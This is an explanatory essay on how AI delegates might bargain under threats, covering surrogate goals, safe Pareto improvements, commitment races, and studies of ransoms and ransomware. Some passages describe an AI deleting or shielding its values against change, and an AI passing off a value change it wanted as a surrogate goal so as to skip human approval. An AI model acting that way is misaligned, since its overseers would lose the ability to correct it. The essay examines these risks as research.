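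Gauthier could have avoided this result by requiring the disposition to be useful at the time of acting. But Parfit pointed out that this would undermine his defence of promises because, as in MacIntosh's objection, being trustworthy may stop being useful once the other side has done its part. Parfit also considered a less crude disposition, to ignore threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous. Gauthier had answered that any exception might make the disposition less valuable. On the island, for example, if the man gave in whenever rescuers were in sight, a threatener who knew this could wait for a ship and order him to send it away.

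Yudkowsky and Soares would treat the lapse like the blackmailer's error. If giving in to threats means a life of slavery, and slavery is half as bad as death, refusing is the better policy as long as the chance of a lapse is below one half. If giving in means losing only a coconut, and death is a million times worse, that chance must be below one in a million. So they could agree with Parfit about the coconut if the threatener were careless enough and could never ask for more.

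They would still disagree when lapses were rare. Their agent would refuse and die, because the best policy requires it. Parfit seems right about the act. The bomb is already there, and the man's refusal can't change the fact that he was threatened. Parfit argued that having the disposition protects someone, and that the acts it leads to are unwelcome side effects. Refusing may deter other threateners if they are watching, but there are none on the island.

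For a principal choosing a delegate, Parfit's concession that it can be rational to make oneself a threat-ignorer matters more than his objection. He also described a man whose children a robber threatens to kill unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him visibly irrational for a while, so the robber sees that threats are useless and is likely to leave. While the drug lasts, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Bob can stay rational and send a delegate that refuses for him. But the delegate may also do things that don't help him, such as ignoring a reasonable demand that it mistakes for a threat. Its refusal should be temporary, like the drug, and cover no more than the negotiation requires.

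Parfit's objection applies again if Bob can overrule the delegate, because he would tell it to give in, just as Ann would call off her own delegate's retaliation. He can keep that power only if Ann believes he will use it less than half the time.

The milder rule answers Parfit better than total refusal does. The bomb would also kill the man who sets it off, and he would gain only a coconut. If he values his life at a million coconuts, the islander can hand over the coconut all but about once in a million times, and the threat still won't be worth making. The islander would almost certainly live to meet the rescue party. He would have to refuse more often if the threatener demanded years of labour, because the threatener would have more to gain. The rule also assumes that the threatener cares about a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and someone who forgets whom he is threatening may not.

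## Make carried-out threats harmless: surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Refusing protects Bob only as far as it stops Ann from threatening him. If she threatens him anyway and follows through, he is left with 3. Bob can make that outcome less bad by giving his delegate a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that Ann can threaten instead of the lane. The delegate gives in as often as before, but a threat that Ann carries out no longer hurts Bob.

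Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a list of research on the subject, Tobias Baumann first published it in 2017 and coined the name. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagined a woman who faces death threats from someone who wants her money. She changes her values so that she also badly wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out that threat, she survives.

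Oesterheld and colleagues used burning money instead of a sphere. In the lane example, suppose Ann can burn money worth 4 to her. Bob's delegate treats that as if she had let the lane decay, so she can now threaten to maintain the lane and burn the money if Bob stops contributing.

| What happens | Ann | Bob | Bob's payoff as his delegate counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob keeps contributing | 10 | 8 | 8 |
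| Bob stops and Ann lets the lane decay | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bob stops, and Ann maintains the lane and burns 4 | 2 | 10 | 3 |

Ann still gets 10 if the threat works and 2 if it fails. The delegate still compares 8 for giving in with 3 for refusing. If the delegate gives in four times out of five, Ann averages 8.4 with either threat, but Bob's average when threatened rises from 7 to 8.4.

Bob still loses 2 whenever his delegate gives in. Baumann noted that surrogate goals don't reduce this loss but can be combined with other defences. If Bob's delegate follows the rule of giving in just under half the time, Bob gets about 5.5 on average when Ann threatens the lane and about 9 when she threatens to burn money. Ann still gets slightly less than 6 in both cases, so she has no reason to threaten him. Baumann suggested adopting the surrogate goal before any defence that makes threats less profitable,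 so that any punishment from threateners for that defence falls on the surrogate.

### What the delegate has to get right

A delegate that dislikes burning money might waste Bob's resources trying to stop anyone from burning it. Baumann's sphere avoids this problem because such spheres hardly ever occur naturally. The goal could also be dormant, so that the delegate objects to burning money only when someone does it to carry out a threat. But then the delegate has to distinguish threats from offers of trade, which Baumann thought was quite difficult.

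Carrying out the surrogate threat should also hurt the threatener about as much as carrying out the real one. If burning money hurts Ann much less than letting the lane decay, she will threaten Bob more often, and if it hurts her more, she will go back to threatening the lane. She might also combine the two to make her threat bigger. To prevent this, Baumann proposed letting the surrogate harm grow without limit, so that a threatener who wants a bigger threat can threaten to burn more.

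Ann also has to believe that the delegate has the surrogate goal. People usually infer what someone values from what they do, but Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a surrogate goal that never interferes with anything else leaves no such evidence. The delegate could spend money on the goal to prove that it has it, but that would be wasteful. Bob could instead let Ann inspect the delegate or test it on imaginary threats.

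Inspection won't reassure Ann if Bob can overrule the delegate. He doesn't mind her burning money, and he would rather have 10 than 8, so he would cancel every concession to a surrogate threat. Ann can foresee this and threaten the lane instead. Bob therefore has to give up control over this decision, just as Ann has to give up control over retaliation to make her threats credible.

The delegate may also have a reason to undo the change. Yudkowsky, who had independently thought of a similar scheme, objected that an agent that now cares about the sphere has the same reason as before to protect its goals, so it might adopt another surrogate, or delete the surrogate so that nobody could threaten it. Baumann answered that the agent could commit to keeping its new values, but admitted that it wasn't clear how to do this without also preventing useful changes. He thought an updateless agent would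 avoid the problem, because it would take surrogate threats seriously whenever that was the best policy for its original goals.

### Improving on an outcome that nobody can predict

Ann and Bob could try to avoid a failed threat by settling the dispute beforehand, but each would compare the settlement with what they expect from bargaining. If both expect to win, no settlement will appeal to both.

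Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, looked for changes that don't depend on such predictions. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the delegates' instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the delegates would have bargained.

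In the paper's main example, two countries want the same desert. If both claim it with an army, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. A country does worse without an army whatever the other does, because an armed neighbour will invade. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission and can't predict what the commission will choose.

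The parliaments can improve on this by telling both commissions to use no army and to treat two unarmed claims as if they led to a war worth −3. The commissions then face the same choices with the same payoffs, so they should claim the desert as often as before. But if both claim it, each country gets 1 instead of −3. Each instruction must apply only if the other country has issued the same one, since otherwise an armed country could invade an unarmed one.

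In the game's symmetric equilibrium, where each side's choice is a best response to the other's, each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't have to believe that prediction, because they gain more if war was more likely than that and lose nothing if it was never going to happen.

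The result depends on two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options does not affect their other choices. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is more doubtful for language models, which might play a game described as a war differently from one with the same payoffs described as an unarmed quarrel.

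Sometimes one principal can bring about a safe improvement alone. In another of the paper's examples, two robots share a resource that one manages and the other might steal. The owner of the second robot tells it not to steal, but to value its remaining options as if it were stealing under tight supervision. The first robot can then stop guarding the resource, and neither owner is worse off.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under their assumptions, deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem becomes much easier if the principals can invent new options for their delegates and decide what each combination of options will lead to.

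*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies a version of this approach. The delegates make moves that mean nothing in themselves, such as writing a word on paper, and their principals have committed to turning each result into real actions. The principals can also burn money or pay each other. In 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player, payments made improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did.

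They also showed how to involve an outsider. Two drivers heading for each other get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Their total is 6 unless they crash, in which case it is −18. Suppose the drivers agree to play with tokens instead. If the tokens crash, both drivers must swerve in reality and together pay 24 to whoever holds a bet on that result. Each pays half, so each still ends up with −9 and has the same reasons to swerve or not as before.

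The drivers can sell the bet beforehand and keep the proceeds whatever happens. A buyer who expects each driver to dare one time in six will pay up to 2/3 for it, because the tokens would then crash one time in 36. Before the sale, the drivers must not bind themselves to anything except the token game. Otherwise they could raise the price by committing to plans that make a token crash more likely.

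### Would each side choose to take part?

A bargainer may refuse an improvement because agreeing to it might encourage the other side to bargain harder. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem for delegates that can read each other's code. Each principal chooses the program she expects to do best, given her beliefs about the program the other will send.

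In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. One principal gets 3 from the first time slot and 1 from the second, and the other principal gets the reverse. Both get 1 from a third slot and nothing if the assistants fail to agree. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite, the meeting doesn't take place.

A *renegotiation program* first works out what would happen if both sides used their ordinary programs. If the result is wasteful, it proposes a replacement that is at least as good for both sides, and it switches only if the other program proposes the same one. Here both programs could propose the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that each principal expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one, provided she is certain that other programs won't treat hers worse for being willing to renegotiate.

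The principals may still want different replacements, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of replacements it would accept. The set can depend on the other program, and a fixed rule picks an outcome that both sets include. An agreement is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Each principal can safely add to its set some outcomes that give the other side only the least it could get from any efficient agreement, because the other side has no reason to hold out for them.

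Under a similar assumption about beliefs, each principal is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff they could get from an efficient agreement. In the meeting example, that is 1 each. In the lane example, the efficient outcomes are (10, 8) and (6, 10), so Ann would be guaranteed 6 and Bob 8, compared with 2 and 3 after a failed threat today.

But if Ann were sure of getting 6 after a failed threat, she would lose nothing by threatening, since she also gets 6 without a threat. The guarantee is worth having only if it doesn't lead her to threaten more often. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) acknowledges a related flaw in the 2024 construction, which makes its fallback offer even to programs that have become more aggressive. The proposed fix is to withdraw the offer from such programs, but CLR has yet to check this formally.

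The proofs also assume that both sides know all the payoffs, read each other's code exactly and choose their programs independently. In unpublished work, CLR found that the main argument doesn't seem to need the independence assumption, but its researchers still want to check what happens when one side commits first.

### Testing surrogate goals on language models

Bob's delegate has to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to a threat to hurt him. In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported trying to make language models do this. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a company demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its business directory and threatens to spread damaging rumours if he refuses. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also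 had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

The researchers asked each model whether the target should give in, and collected 20 answers per scenario. They compared four ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- **Prompting:** a single set of instructions explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats with answers that a model had given to the ordinary versions. They trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
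- **Three-step scaffolding:** one request asked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, a second request had the model rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and a third asked for a decision on the rewritten version.
- **Scaffolding with tuned translation:** this used the same three steps, but with a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had trained on 71 scenarios to do the rewriting.

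In both scaffolding methods, the model decides without seeing the original threat or any mention of surrogate goals, so it can't reason that burning money would do the target no harm.

The main measure compared how often a model gave in to a surrogate threat after the change with how often it had given in to the matching ordinary threat before. The researchers squared the difference between these two rates and averaged it over the scenarios. With only 20 answers per scenario, chance alone produces differences. If a model had a 50% chance of giving in to each threat, the squared difference would average 0.025, as if its behaviour had changed by about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this sampling error, so some results came out slightly below zero. A true value of 0.001 would correspond to a change of about 3 points.

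Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, three-step scaffolding came a close second, and prompting did much worse. This ranking held across the models tested. But GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so its scaffolding results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. When fine-tuning GPT-3.5, training it on its own answers worked better than training it on those of GPT-4, the stronger model.

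Oesterheld and colleagues then looked for side effects. Fine-tuning and scaffolding left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and generally didn't make models more likely to give in to pointless ones. Prompting changed responses to ordinary threats considerably, and its effect on pointless ones varied by model.

The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In these, scaffolding changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. Prompting changed them by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it didn't.

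Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus score much worse, mostly because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores did not fall much. Prompting did make GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. The researchers favoured scaffolding because it came close to the best match and had the fewest side effects.

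The models were from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The researchers also had to adjust the prompts before testing. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made it trivial to match their responses. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The final prompts told the models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones, with examples of each. The experiment therefore shows that builders can make a model treat two threats alike, but not how often models give in without such instructions.

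The experiment also didn't test whether a threatener who could choose would threaten to burn money instead of hurting the target. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might fight back, for example by answering a smear campaign with advertisements. It is much less clear how a delegate should respond to a surrogate threat in that case. Oesterheld and colleagues suggested that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

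### If Ann threatens the lane anyway

If carrying out either threat costs Ann 4, she has no reason to choose the harmless one. Bob can give her a reason by having his delegate treat burning 3.9 as if it were a decayed lane. A failed surrogate threat then leaves her with 2.1 instead of 2. The lower cost also makes threatening slightly more attractive, because she now breaks even when Bob gives in just over 49 per cent of the time, instead of 50.

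Bob could instead tell his delegate to give in less often to threats against the lane. But if Ann hasn't noticed the surrogate goal, she will threaten the lane anyway and carry out more of her threats. If the delegate gives in equally often to both kinds of threat, Bob is no worse off than he would be without the surrogate, even when Ann ignores it.

The discount is harder to choose when Bob doesn't know Ann's costs. Suppose a decayed lane is worth 3 to her, so carrying out the threat costs her 3 instead of 4. She will then prefer carrying it out to burning 3.9. If Bob accepts a burning of 2.5, she has a reason to use the surrogate whether her real cost is 3 or 4. But if it is 4, she can now gain by threatening him whenever he gives in more than 38 per cent of the time. Baumann recognised this trade-off between deflecting threats and reducing the cost of carrying them out. A small discount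 is enough only if Bob knows Ann's costs well.

Surrogate goals are also harder to use when a threat affects several people. If a decayed lane would harm three of Bob's neighbours as well as Bob, Ann's real threat puts pressure on all of them, but a threat to burn money may influence only Bob's delegate. Baumann thought the people under threat would need a shared way of matching real goals to surrogate ones, and he didn't know how they could coordinate on one.

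### Harder bargaining when failure is cheap

A surrogate goal also gives Bob a reason to be more stubborn, because he loses nothing when his delegate refuses and Ann burns her money. She still ends up with 2, so his stubbornness hurts only her. CLR compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

CLR's agenda considers two conditions that might prevent this. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side goes along with the improvement. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not go along.

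The first condition protects Ann. Suppose Bob's delegate gives in to four out of five threats against the lane but only two out of five threats to burn money. Ann then averages 8.4 from threatening the lane and 5.2 from threatening to burn money, so she threatens the lane.

The second condition protects Bob from threateners who ignore the surrogate. Suppose he expects everyone to threaten the surrogate instead of the lane, so he builds a delegate that gives in to only two out of five threats of either kind. This delegate satisfies participation independence because it treats both threats alike. But if he had known people would go on threatening the lane, he would have had it give in to four out of five. Someone who threatens the lane now leaves him with an average of 5 instead of 7.

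CLR hasn't settled whether both conditions are necessary, but it suggests that the order of decisions matters. If Bob decides how firm to be after adopting the surrogate goal, he knows that refusing won't hurt him. If he lets a delegate that already has the goal decide, the delegate counts a failed threat as 3 and has no reason to become more stubborn. Bob would have to avoid adjusting its firmness himself, or choosing firmer delegates later because his losses had been small.

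A threatener may also respond to someone's willingness to accept an improvement, for example by bargaining harder, without taking part in the improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that principals don't expect this. CLR supports the assumption by arguing that someone who bargains harder could lose the fallback offer, which would defeat the purpose of doing so. But it also notes that agents may judge each other by rough signs, such as whether they use these improvements at all, and bargain harder with those who do.

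### Agreeing on which improvement

Ann and Bob may both want an improvement but disagree about which one. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. In the meeting example, they could replace a missed meeting with the third slot, which gives them 1 each, or toss a coin to choose between the first two, which gives them 2 each on average. Ann might also insist that any replacement be the slot worth 3 to her.

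The guarantee from DiGiovanni and colleagues solves part of the problem by giving each side at least its worst payoff from an efficient agreement. They also proved that principals don't always have a reason to guarantee more than that, so two assistants may end up with the third slot when a coin toss would have been better for both.

Allowing payments between players can make it harder for them to agree on a safe Pareto improvement, because they can then also argue about how to share the gains. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments generally had this effect in their random games, where they compared what each player gained from their favourite improvement with what they gained from the other player's favourite. Even if the players failed to agree, neither would end up below the original outcome, because they would be choosing only among improvements on it.

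### Closing off the option

CLR also worries that people or early AI systems will accidentally rule out these improvements. An agent that rushes to commit to a demand, as in a commitment race, may leave no room for such an improvement. A developer might also forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. But such an AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach a human, so CLR suggests making an exception for that case.

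The exception has its own drawback, because an AI could describe a change it wanted for other reasons as a surrogate goal. Bob can avoid this by giving his delegate the surrogate goal before sending it to bargain, so that it never needs permission to change its own values. CLR plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that rule out safe improvements. Its researchers report that, in their experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about such improvements, even when given substantial background material, so Bob probably shouldn't rely on his delegate to think of one.

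## Does refusing to give in stop threats from being made?

The case for refusal assumes that Ann looks at Bob's delegate before deciding whether to threaten him. If she sees that it never gives in, she does better to leave him alone. But Ann can also commit in advance, by sending a delegate that threatens everyone who stops contributing and always follows through, without checking whom it is dealing with. Bob's refusal won't stop this delegate from making its threat or carrying it out, so he does better to give in and get 8 than to refuse and get 3.

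The *symmetry objection* is that if Bob gains by refusing to let Ann's threats influence him, Ann also gains by refusing to let his refusals influence her. The table shows their payoffs, with Ann's first, when each can choose between two delegates.

| | Bob's delegate never gives in | Bob's delegate gives in only to threateners it can't deter |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's delegate threatens only those who would give in | 6, 10 | 6, 10 |
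| Ann's delegate threatens everyone | 2, 3 | 10, 8 |

Whichever delegate Ann sends, Bob does at least as well with the flexible delegate as with the firm one. His only reason to send the firm one is that Ann may see his choice and respond by choosing the top row. Similarly, Ann's only reason to send the delegate that threatens everyone is that Bob may see her choice and respond by choosing the right-hand column.

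If neither can see the other's delegate in time, they have to guess. Ann does better by threatening everyone if she thinks fewer than half of all delegates are firm. Bob does better by refusing if he thinks it will stop more than 5/7 of threats. Suppose Ann believes that 30 per cent of delegates are firm, and Bob believes that 80 per cent of threateners check whether a delegate is firm before threatening it. Both beliefs could be true. Ann then threatens and Bob refuses, which is sensible given what each believes, but the lane decays and they get 2 and 3.

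*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) applies this objection to the advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He argued that the advice solves the problem only if nearly everyone follows it, or if the other side chooses its policy in response to yours. But fear of being exploited kept you from choosing your policy in response to theirs, and they may have had the same fear.

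He also doubted that capable AI systems would all settle on the same approach. Two systems can accept the same decision theory and still model a dispute differently or notice different evidence. The best approach for each depends on whom it has had to deal with. Updateless agents, which follow the plan that would have looked best before they learned their situation, face this problem too. If each keeps the other's demand from affecting its own, each must again choose without knowing what the other will do.

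DiGiovanni expected capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, since more kinds of bargainer will accept a fair demand than a greedy one, but he thought people were too confident about this. The symmetry objection seems to justify similar caution. It shows that refusal need not deter anyone, but it doesn't show that threateners are as likely to bind themselves as targets are.

### Racing to commit

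If the side that commits first gets its way, both sides have a reason to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) described agents who consider only the future consequences of their acts as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to yield without retaliating, and they yield to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. The first to commit can therefore control the other. Both would do better if they took time to learn and think, but each is tempted to commit while it still knows very little.

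An agent commits "first", in his sense, if the other agent learns of the commitment while it can still change its own plans, regardless of which agent committed earlier. Ann can bind herself in March and still lose to Bob, who binds himself in May, if Bob has never heard of her commitment and she has to respond to his.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of how a race to commit can end. Two AI systems want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of it. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they find out, and then neither successor can back down.

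Suppose two systems are bargaining over a resource worth 100. Incompatible demands destroy it, and if both systems wait, they split it equally. A system that locks in a demand for 60 gets 60 if the other waits and 0 if the other also locks in 60. A system that waits gets 50 if the other waits and 40 if the other locks in. Locking in is therefore better if the chance that the other does so is below one fifth. If each independently locks in one fifth of the time, neither can do better by changing its own strategy, and they destroy the resource one time in 25.

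Races to lock in a demand are most dangerous when the winner takes nearly everything. If the demand is 90 instead of 60, a system that waits may be left with only 10, so it has less to lose by locking in. The break-even chance rises to four fifths, and the systems destroy the resource 64 per cent of the time.

Faster verification helps only if it takes little time compared with the period over which the systems might commit. If each picks a random moment in a ten-day period and verification takes a day, there is a 19 per cent chance that both commit before either can see what the other did. If verification takes an hour, the chance is below 1 per cent. But if both systems commit within the same hour, hour-long verification is too slow. Ann and Bob could agree that no commitment binds until both have had time to read it, but they would then have to prevent each other from making secret commitments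 outside the agreement.

Fair-minded agents can end up in conflict too. Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems that commit to punishing bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same proportion of the most they could hope to gain. Suppose they are dividing 100 and the system that uses Nash's rule has no use for more than 60. Nash's rule splits the 100 equally, while the other rule gives that system 37.5 and its opponent 62.5. If each demands the share its own rule gives it, each treats the other as a bully and they go to war.

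Human society has few feuds like this, but he gave several reasons to expect less restraint from advanced AI. People can rarely commit to lifelong revenge, but an AI system may need only a change to its code to do so. Its commitments may also be easier to believe. It may be harder to retaliate against, and may not expect to live among powerful peers who will remember that it gave in. He held these views tentatively and said he wasn't certain the problem was a big one.

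Under Yudkowsky's rule, a bargainer accepts unfair demands just rarely enough that making them brings no gain. This seems to remove the reason to race to demand first, since demanding earlier doesn't improve the result. The rule works when one side demands and the other responds, but if both have already committed to demanding 60, neither can still respond.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), proposes a way to limit the damage from such collisions. Each side commits to a share of a pie without looking at the other's commitment. If both claim 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51. Both end up with 47. The extra punishment is necessary because otherwise a side could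 claim 70 and still get 49 if the claim failed, so it would risk nothing by trying.

Extending the rule to other claims gives each side 200 − 3*D* when both claim *D*. If both claim 60, each gets 20, much less than the 50 each would get if both claimed 50. If both claim two thirds of the total or more, neither gets anything.

A few days after publishing the post, its author found a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose Bob adds an exception to the rule and will yield to anyone who bound herself without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, since the exception can't have encouraged her. But if people like Bob generally add it, those who bind themselves early and in ignorance win again. The author concluded that the rule might still keep a small overlap between claims from growing into a disaster.

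### What might break the tie

Targets may outnumber threateners, and they all benefit if threats are unprofitable. In the lane example, Ann gains nothing on average once half the people she threatens refuse. But if Bob is one of a thousand potential targets, his refusal barely changes that proportion, and he loses 5 whenever she follows through. He would therefore prefer to give in while the other 999 refuse.

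AI delegates could change this, because one vendor can make the same choice for many customers at once. If 600 of the thousand use a delegate that refuses, Ann loses 0.8 on average each time she threatens somebody at random. Threateners can also buy identical delegates, and each benefits when the others carry out their threats. But a vendor that supplied both kinds would have its own customers wrecking each other's lanes, so it has a commercial reason to supply only one. It might not choose refusal, especially if its largest customers expect to do most of the threatening.

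Inspection helps targets if their policies are public before anyone plans a threat. That may often be the case, since a delegate on general sale can be examined for months before a particular dispute leads to a threat. Ann could avoid looking at Bob's policy, hoping he will notice her ignorance and decide he can't influence her. This helps her only if his delegate gives in to threateners who don't know its policy. If it refuses regardless of why she didn't look, she has given up useful information.

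Reputation can favour either side. If Bob refuses and Ann follows through, he gets 3 instead of 8. Each later threat that his refusal prevents saves him 2, so it has to prevent at least three to make up for his loss. Ann loses 4 by following through and gains 4 from each later threat that succeeds because of it, so one extra success makes up for her loss. On these numbers, Ann has more reason than Bob to protect her reputation. Bob would have more reason if she rarely had lane disputes and he had them with dozens of neighbours.

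### Threats that fail by mistake

A threat can also fail because Ann is wrong about what Bob wants. Suppose one Bob in five has another way to reach the public road, so a decayed lane leaves him with 9 instead of 3. He will refuse even without a policy of refusing threats, because 9 is more than the 8 he gets by giving in. Ann can't tell which kind of Bob she is facing. If the others all give in, she gets 8.4 on average by making the threat and 6 by not making it. She makes it, and the lane decays in one dispute out of five, although everyone acted sensibly on what they knew.

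Every Bob would like her to believe he has another road, whether or not he does, so she can't take his word for it. DiGiovanni gives a similar example, in which two sides could avoid a fight by dividing the prize according to each one's chance of winning it. The deal breaks down if one side suspects the other of exaggerating its strength and can't check.

Delegates may be better at this than people are. Bob's delegate could give a map of his land to a program that both sides trust, and the program could tell Ann only whether he has another road. Ann would then stop threatening the Bobs who have one, which would prevent the failed threats. But the check would also expose the Bobs who have no other road, since anyone who declined it would look vulnerable, and Ann would go on threatening them unless they refused to give in.

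### Hostages and ransoms

The United States has officially refused concessions to kidnappers since the 1970s, while several European governments have reportedly paid ransoms, usually without admitting it. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study by the think tank New America, compared the results using data on 1,185 Westerners kidnapped by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. Jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from the European Union and 25 per cent of those from the United States. The study found no clear sign that kidnappers singled out citizens of countries known to pay.

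In *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions and used a statistical model to detect changes in the rate of kidnapping. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiations between 2001 and 2013 had encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries.

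Both findings could be right. Ransoms may make kidnapping more attractive in general, while kidnappers may take whichever foreigner they can reach and find out the nationality later. In that case, a country that refuses to pay makes all foreigners slightly safer, but its own citizens gain very little and its hostages suffer for the policy. Bob faces the same problem as one of a thousand targets. Neither study can isolate the effect of policy, because governments hide payments and kidnappers choose places where foreigners are easy to capture.

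Ann can examine a delegate more easily than a kidnapper can check a passport, so a refusing delegate should protect its principal better than the American ban on concessions to kidnappers protects travellers. The protection disappears if the principal can pay separately. After a review in 2015, the American government kept the ban for itself but indicated that it wouldn't prosecute families for paying ransoms. A kidnapper who knows this has less reason to care about the ban.

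Some governments have tried to stop victims from paying. In 1991, Italy passed a law under which magistrates freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's family. Kidnappings for ransom declined, but they had already been falling from their peak in the late 1970s, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 banned public bodies from paying ransomware gangs, which lock or steal data and demand money. In July 2025, the British government announced plans for a similar ban for the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure. Other private firms would have to notify the authorities before paying.

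Ransomware victims have been paying less often even without a ban. Coveware, a company that negotiates with the gangs, reported that the share of its cases in which the victim paid fell from 85 per cent in early 2019 to 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that total ransoms fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Yet the gangs listed more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any earlier year. Better backups and police operations probably account for part of the fall in payments, so these figures don't show the effect of refusal alone.

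Attacks can remain profitable even when most victims refuse to pay. If a gang demands $100,000 and an attack costs it $5,000, it makes a profit as long as more than one victim in 20 pays. If the share who pay falls from 85 to 23 per cent, the gang loses almost three quarters of its income, but attacking still makes money. The gang may attack more people to make up the loss.

Refusing to give in is a much weaker deterrent against ransomware than against Ann's threat in the lane example, because a gang loses almost nothing by publishing stolen data, while Ann loses 4 if Bob refuses and she carries out her threat. Ransomware therefore barely meets Gauthier's condition that carrying out a threat must hurt the threatener. Threats by AI delegates could come to resemble ransomware if they become very cheap to make. A delegate that can threaten a million firms for a few cents each needs only a handful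 of them to pay, provided it loses little when the rest refuse.

### The power to blow up a negotiation

Bargainers might also stop making threats because they gain nothing from them. Heinicke, Mill and Orzen tested this in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (2024) with 742 people in the United States who bargained online for real money. Each played up to 11 rounds with changing partners. A pair had 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens by sending each other proposals. If they failed, each received a fallback payment of 30 to 60 tokens, which both knew in advance.

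In one version, one player in each pair could respond to a failed negotiation by wiping out the other's payment, but doing so reduced their own to 9 tokens. In another, that player first had to arm this option, and the other player saw a warning if they armed it during the talks. A control group bargained without the option. Partners couldn't build a reputation, so a player who cared only about money would never have used it.

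About 85 per cent of the players who had the option never used it, and over 97 per cent of negotiations ended without anyone using it. But their partners expected it to be used much more often than it was, and they made concessions. Once a player had armed the option, the other side's offers rose by about 8 tokens.

Even so, the players with the weapon earned no more overall than the control group, while their partners earned 2.5 tokens less per round. Those players got better terms when they reached a deal, but they lost money whenever they used the weapon. They also pushed partners into deals even when the two fallback payments together were worth more. In those situations, agreements became 24 percentage points more common when players had to arm the weapon openly.

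There was one important exception to the average, in the case where the target had the most to lose and the threatener the least. When the partner had a fallback of 60 and the armed player had only 30, the players who could arm openly gained almost 7 tokens and their partners lost almost 10.

This experiment probably carries over to delegates only in part. The players couldn't bind themselves to use the option, whereas Ann can bind her delegate. Their partners couldn't announce that they never gave in, so Heinicke and colleagues measured the value of having the option against people who hadn't prepared for it. About half of those who used the option said they did so out of curiosity or anger. A builder can try to keep both out of a delegate, but then the other side has less to fear from it. Ann would have to replace the fear of an angry human with a verifiable commitment, which starts a race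 to commit first.

### When refusal would deter

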